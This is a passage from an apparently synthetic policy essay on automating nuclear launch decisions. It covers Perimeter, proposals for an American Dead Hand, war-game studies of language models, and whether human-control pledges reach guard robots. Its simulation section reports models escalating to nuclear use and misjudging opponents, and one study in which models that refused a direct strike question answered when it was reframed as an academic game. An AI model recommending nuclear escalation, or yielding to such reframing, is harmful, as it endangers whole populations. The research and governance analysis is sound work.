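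Wrong inputs could satisfy Perimeter's conditions. Requiring both explosions and silence from the leadership greatly reduces this risk if the two errors are unrelated. In a crisis where the leader has already given permission, a one in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report nuclear explosions and a one in 100 chance that the command post has lost contact at the same moment would give a one in 100,000 chance of both. But a heavy conventional attack on Moscow could shake the sensors and cut the communication lines at the same time. If half of the false reports came with a loss of contact, the chance of both would be one in 2,000, or 50 times higher.

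These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters when the leader gives the preliminary command. Normally, the leader would give it only after the early warning system had detected an attack. In a crisis, the leader could give it earlier, which would leave fewer steps between a mistake and a launch.

Podvig therefore worries most about the assessment of warning data and the decision to issue the preliminary command. Computers already do much of this work. The chapter in Podvig's book suggests that if the satellites reported enough launches, the signal might go to the highest levels automatically, without an officer confirming it. So a large false alarm, like the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, could get less human checking than a small one.

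### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were leaving leaders too little time to respond, and that an attack might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. They wrote that the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

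Schwartz and Horowitz found very few scholars who favour automating nuclear use. Even supporters of AI in other nuclear tasks tend to oppose it. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, for example, think AI could improve early warning and help verify arms control agreements, but want a human in the loop for every decision about targets and use. Other critics fear that the software would fail, that an enemy would hack it, or that it would act too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

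The Soviet program VRYAN shows how biased data could distort such a system's output. VRYAN was a computer model that estimated the risk of an American first strike but could not launch weapons. Soviet officials fed it selective information that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, so its estimates made their fears look like the result of a calculation. According to an American intelligence review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

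Lowther and McGiffin identify a real problem, since a shorter flight time leaves less time to decide. But the United States has missile submarines that an attacker is very unlikely to find, so it does not have to launch within minutes to be able to retaliate. Perimeter waits for explosions, but a system that launched before them would have to rely on early warning, which has produced false alarms.

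### Whether an automated threat is believable

An automatic system might also make a threat more convincing. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine cannot back down as easily, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain with two samples of the public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In another, he threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO did so. The researchers also varied whether Putin would control the launch or an AI system would order it automatically.

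| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 adults, 2023 | About 1,060 adults, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Participants were less willing to cross the line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |

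The 2023 version stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The researchers removed this strong wording from the later versions. MPs estimated the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both kinds of explicit threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

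The results are modest evidence that automation strengthens a threat. Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect. In the 2023 study, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat.

Participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could find this very hard to confirm, because it would need to know how secret software was configured. If it doubted that the system was on, automation would add little to the threat. The study also measured beliefs about accidents, not how often such a system would fail.

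During a public quarrel with President Trump in the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded him how dangerous the "legendary 'Dead Hand'", as Perimeter is also known, could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate" areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*. The exchange shows that mentioning the system can provoke a show of force, but Medvedev's remark was too vague to test the effect of an explicit automated threat.

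### Language models in simulated crises

Perimeter's conditions are simple enough to write as fixed rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could instead advise people on what to do in a crisis. Researchers test them by giving them a fictional crisis and a list of possible actions.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early trial in 2024. They put five language models in charge of invented countries for a simulated 14-day crisis, with 27 actions to choose from, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All the models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

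In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models used nuclear weapons far more often. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

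| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are those meant for the battlefield. Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use.

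Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war is two cases and Gemini's 7% is one. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and in both of GPT-5.2's cases this turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Claude had no cases, but this is weak reassurance, because a model that started such a war in 19% of games would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 14.

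GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the change. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The models also misjudged each other. Before the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only threaten one. GPT-5.2 then attacked, ending the game. An adviser that makes this mistake could encourage a leader to push an opponent who has been restrained so far.

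The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

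The gap between the two studies is partly due to their counting different things. Payne counts games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independent of other turns, it would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. That is still well below 64%, so the design of the games must also matter. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and each game had a winner and a loser.

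Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The rate also varied by country, from an average of 10% when the models advised the United States to 31% when they advised North Korea. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in policy, so it is not necessarily a bias.

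Wording can affect models' answers more than these averages suggest. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching one would win without retaliation. Several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models Touchent tested recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

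### What a simulation can show about advice

These trials are useful for finding faults in a model. If it recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next, its advice is unreliable whatever the right answer is. An officer would have to ask more than once to see the disagreement, and even consistent answers can be wrong. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

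The trials cannot show how likely a model is to recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Their scenarios leave out much of what leaders would do, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In a small check by Jensen and colleagues, models that were allowed to reject the listed options did so in 19% of escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

Human players also use nuclear weapons in games. In a war game that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, teams of officers, officials and academics played through a crisis. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the teams that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. These results can't be compared directly with the models' results because the games were different. A trial by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people and models in the same crisis, a conflict between the United States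 and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the human experts.

People also have to decide whether to follow a model's advice. A leader might ignore a reckless recommendation or, when tired, accept it because of automation bias. To measure the effect of such advice, researchers would need to give some experienced officials a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and for tests of the complete systems that governments use, since the instructions and documents given to a model can change its answers.

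### AI in launch decisions today

No public evidence shows that any state lets an AI model decide on a nuclear launch, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to have humans make that decision. Russia and the United States use automation to assess missile warnings. Russia has also upgraded a command post whose launch procedure may have an automatic mode. In his published remarks about that mode, Khalin mentions automation but not AI, and a system can check three fixed conditions without AI.

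Language models are already entering defence and national security work, and they may influence nuclear decisions. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the people who prepare assessments for leaders may use the same tools as everyone else. An analyst might ask a model to list a government's options in a crisis, and a colleague might shorten the list for a minister. If the list included a nuclear threat that the same model would have omitted on another run, the minister would probably never find out.

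## Promises of human control and whether they cover guard robots

At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Some of the promises also cover work that informs the decision, but none mentions guard robots. The rules for these robots are mostly national, and many are voluntary.

### Who has promised what

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the three states promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They also endorsed procedures that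 give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options.

Pakistan accepted the same wording in September 2024, when more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI. China attended but did not endorse it.

Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This promise is narrower because it doesn't cover informing the decision. It was also an understanding between two leaders, not a treaty, and Biden left office in January 2025. In October 2026, India's representative similarly told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

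Russia, Israel and North Korea have not joined any of these statements. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that none of the three had a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. The closest Russia has come to a promise is a remark in December 2024 by General Karakayev, commander of its missile forces, that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical". Counting it would bring the total to seven, but the remark describes the technology of the time and leaves Russia free to change its position.

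The United States has also put the principle into law, but only as a statement of policy with no penalty attached. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law.

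### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

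No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, Britain and the United States made the 2022 promise but opposed a resolution on the same subject. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the three states objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.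 That seems likely, so the vote is poor evidence that any of the three has abandoned the 2022 promise and better evidence that they want to interpret it themselves.

Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks from AI outside nuclear command systems. A false alarm from a guard robot could be one such risk, though Pakistan does not seem to have had guard robots in mind.

The next Non-Proliferation Treaty review ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on human control. In December 2026, 75 states at a review of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons entirely under human control. ETV Bharat (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

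### Where the promises stop

The Biden–Xi understanding and India's statement cover only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. They would allow a machine to detect an attack, judge how serious it is and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision.

The 2022 promise goes further because it covers actions "critical to informing" the decision. These must include missile warning. They might also include a guard robot's alarm, if reports of intruders at several missile bases reached a president's advisers during a crisis. But Su and colleagues point out that states have not fully explained which actions they consider critical. In calm conditions, a government could reasonably say that a robot's alarm is not critical. The alarm could become critical within minutes if a missile warning followed, and by then it would be too late to add a human check.

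The UN resolution covers command, control and communications systems, but states define those systems differently. The American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, and therefore early warning. China uses the term mainly for the software of its command systems. A guard robot at a fence would normally fall outside both definitions, unless its alarms went directly into a nuclear command network.

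Extending the promises would be difficult because even the existing wording has met resistance from states without nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States included the 2022 wording in a draft declaration on military AI. It removed the wording before the international launch in November, after allies indicated that the subject needed "much more discussion". Some officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use those weapons look legitimate.

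### What covers the guards

The main rule for the US military is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version, which Su and colleagues cited in October 2025, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a lower standard than the one for nuclear weapons. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

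The 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed installations against sudden or very large attacks, provided they target objects, not people. A gun that automatically shot down drones over an air base could therefore qualify, but one that automatically shot intruders could not. It is less clear whether a missile silo counts as a crewed installation, since nobody works there. The exemption applies only to the senior officials' review, so exempt weapons must still meet the requirement for human judgement.

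The directive does not cover unarmed machines or weapons plants run by the Department of Energy. Remotely operated guns at those plants come under the department's 2008 standard, which is voluntary by default.

International rules on physical protection are weaker still for weapons sites. The IAEA's handbook is non-binding, and the treaty on protecting nuclear material excludes material held for military purposes. The handbook's requirement for assessment would be useful at a missile base, but no international body can make a military adopt it.

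The other possible source of rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a non-binding text about what an agreement might contain. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the final hours, and the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control".

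On 21 November 2026 the members gave the group two years to write an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one of the three can block them because the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

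A draft definition from December 2025 suggests which guard machines such an agreement might cover. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working document, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Nevada patrol robot would not count because it had no weapon, and neither would the guns at Y-12 and in Wyoming, because a guard fires them. If the Russian silo gun has an automatic firing mode, it might count even if commanders leave that mode off, because the definition covers what a weapon "can" do. The wording was provisional, and the September text may be narrower.

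Even a binding agreement might do little to protect a trespasser, because the convention applies in armed conflict and guards mostly work in peacetime. If a robotic gun at a missile base shot a lost hiker, the case would probably fall under national law and human rights law instead.

The table shows what each promise or rule covers. "Possibly" means the answer depends on a term that states have not defined or on how they connect the system.

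| Role | 2022 promise | Biden–Xi | UN resolution 80/23 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, unarmed | Possibly, if an alarm informs leaders | No | Only if part of nuclear command | IAEA guidance, written for civilian sites |
| Armed perimeter defence | Possibly, if an alarm informs leaders | No | Only if part of nuclear command | Pentagon directive or Department of Energy standard; Geneva rules if the gun can choose targets and fire by itself |
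| Counter-drone fire | Possibly, if an alarm informs leaders | No | Only if part of nuclear command | Pentagon directive, with its exemption; possibly Geneva rules |
| Reconnaissance, unarmed | Possibly | No | Possibly | None of these |
| Missile warning | Yes | No | Yes, on the American definition | None of these |
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | US policy statement of 2025 |

The Pentagon and Department of Energy rules apply only in the United States. Russia has announced more armed guard robots than any other nuclear-armed state, but it does not appear to have published a comparable rule for them.

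### Is a person in the loop enough?

The best argument for requiring a human in the loop is that it sets a minimum standard engineers can check. They can trace a circuit to see whether a gun will fire, or a launch order will go out, without someone pressing a button. The requirement is also simple enough for rivals to agree on, as Biden and Xi did. But rivals can't check each other's compliance without access to secret equipment. Outsiders have long argued, for example, over whether Perimeter has an automatic mode.

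Critics reply that giving a person a button does not guarantee that the person makes a real decision. Su and colleagues quote experts who argue that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with measurable standards and ways to enforce them.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, but operators in Bandlow and colleagues' model needed 45 seconds to assess an alarm. If a base requires human approval for each shot, guards with only 36 seconds must either approve the shot before they have finished assessing the alarm or let the drone through.

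A person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine. In the earlier worked example, a guard who rejected 99% of false alarms would confirm about 37 false alarms for every real intruder. If the guard saw only the robot's label and a blurred picture, and rejected just 10% of false alarms, they would confirm about 3,285 false alarms and one real one over ten years. Either guard would satisfy a promise of human control, despite this difference in reliability.

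The historical cases support the critics on this point. People had to approve the action in both the American false alarm of June 1980 and the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, but only the officers in 1980 had independent sensor data that put them in a good position to refuse.

This is a reason to add to the requirement rather than drop it, since the officers in 1980 did catch the error. A 2024 UN report summarising states' views on conventional weapons contains a better test. It lists what an operator should have, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the power to limit its targets, area and time of operation, and the ability to interrupt it. A site owner could check each of these in an exercise.

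The Pentagon's preference for the phrase "human judgment" also has a practical basis. Defenders of the phrase say that "in the loop" wrongly suggests someone controlling a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is often impossible. This argument is fair for a missile in flight but weaker for a gun fixed beside a gate, because a cable can keep the guard connected to it throughout.

### What states could add

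At UN talks on military AI in June 2026, participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

Su and colleagues recommend testing standards for AI in nuclear and related systems, with regular reviews and stricter requirements where the risk is higher. They take the idea of risk levels from the European Union's AI Act. Guard robots would be a sensible place to start because sites can test them with staged intrusions, whereas nobody can stage a missile attack to test a warning system. A useful standard would limit both missed detections and false alarms, and require retesting after each software update.

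Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that technology companies made in 2024. This would suit software that advises people, as long as they could still use the older displays. In an armed guard robot it creates a new weakness, because an intruder who triggered the shutdown would disarm the robot.

Reporting incidents would help find rare faults. Pakistan has proposed that each state set up a body to oversee autonomous weapons, investigate what goes wrong and provide redress. Such a body would be more useful if sites also reported near misses and shared the results. A fault with a 5% chance of appearing at any one site in a given year has a 40% chance of appearing at least once among ten sites (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Once one site reports the fault, the other nine can look for it before it affects them. Militaries will object that such reports reveal weak points.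 That is a good reason to keep the reports secret, but sites should still write them.

None of the promises limits the connections between guard systems and nuclear command. The Duluth incident suggests that a workable limit would keep guard alarms and orders to crews on separate circuits. Engineers could check the separation by setting off test alarms and watching what else responded. The limit would also need to cover the Pentagon's planned counter-drone network. Each report on that network should show which sensor produced it and whether a person has confirmed it.
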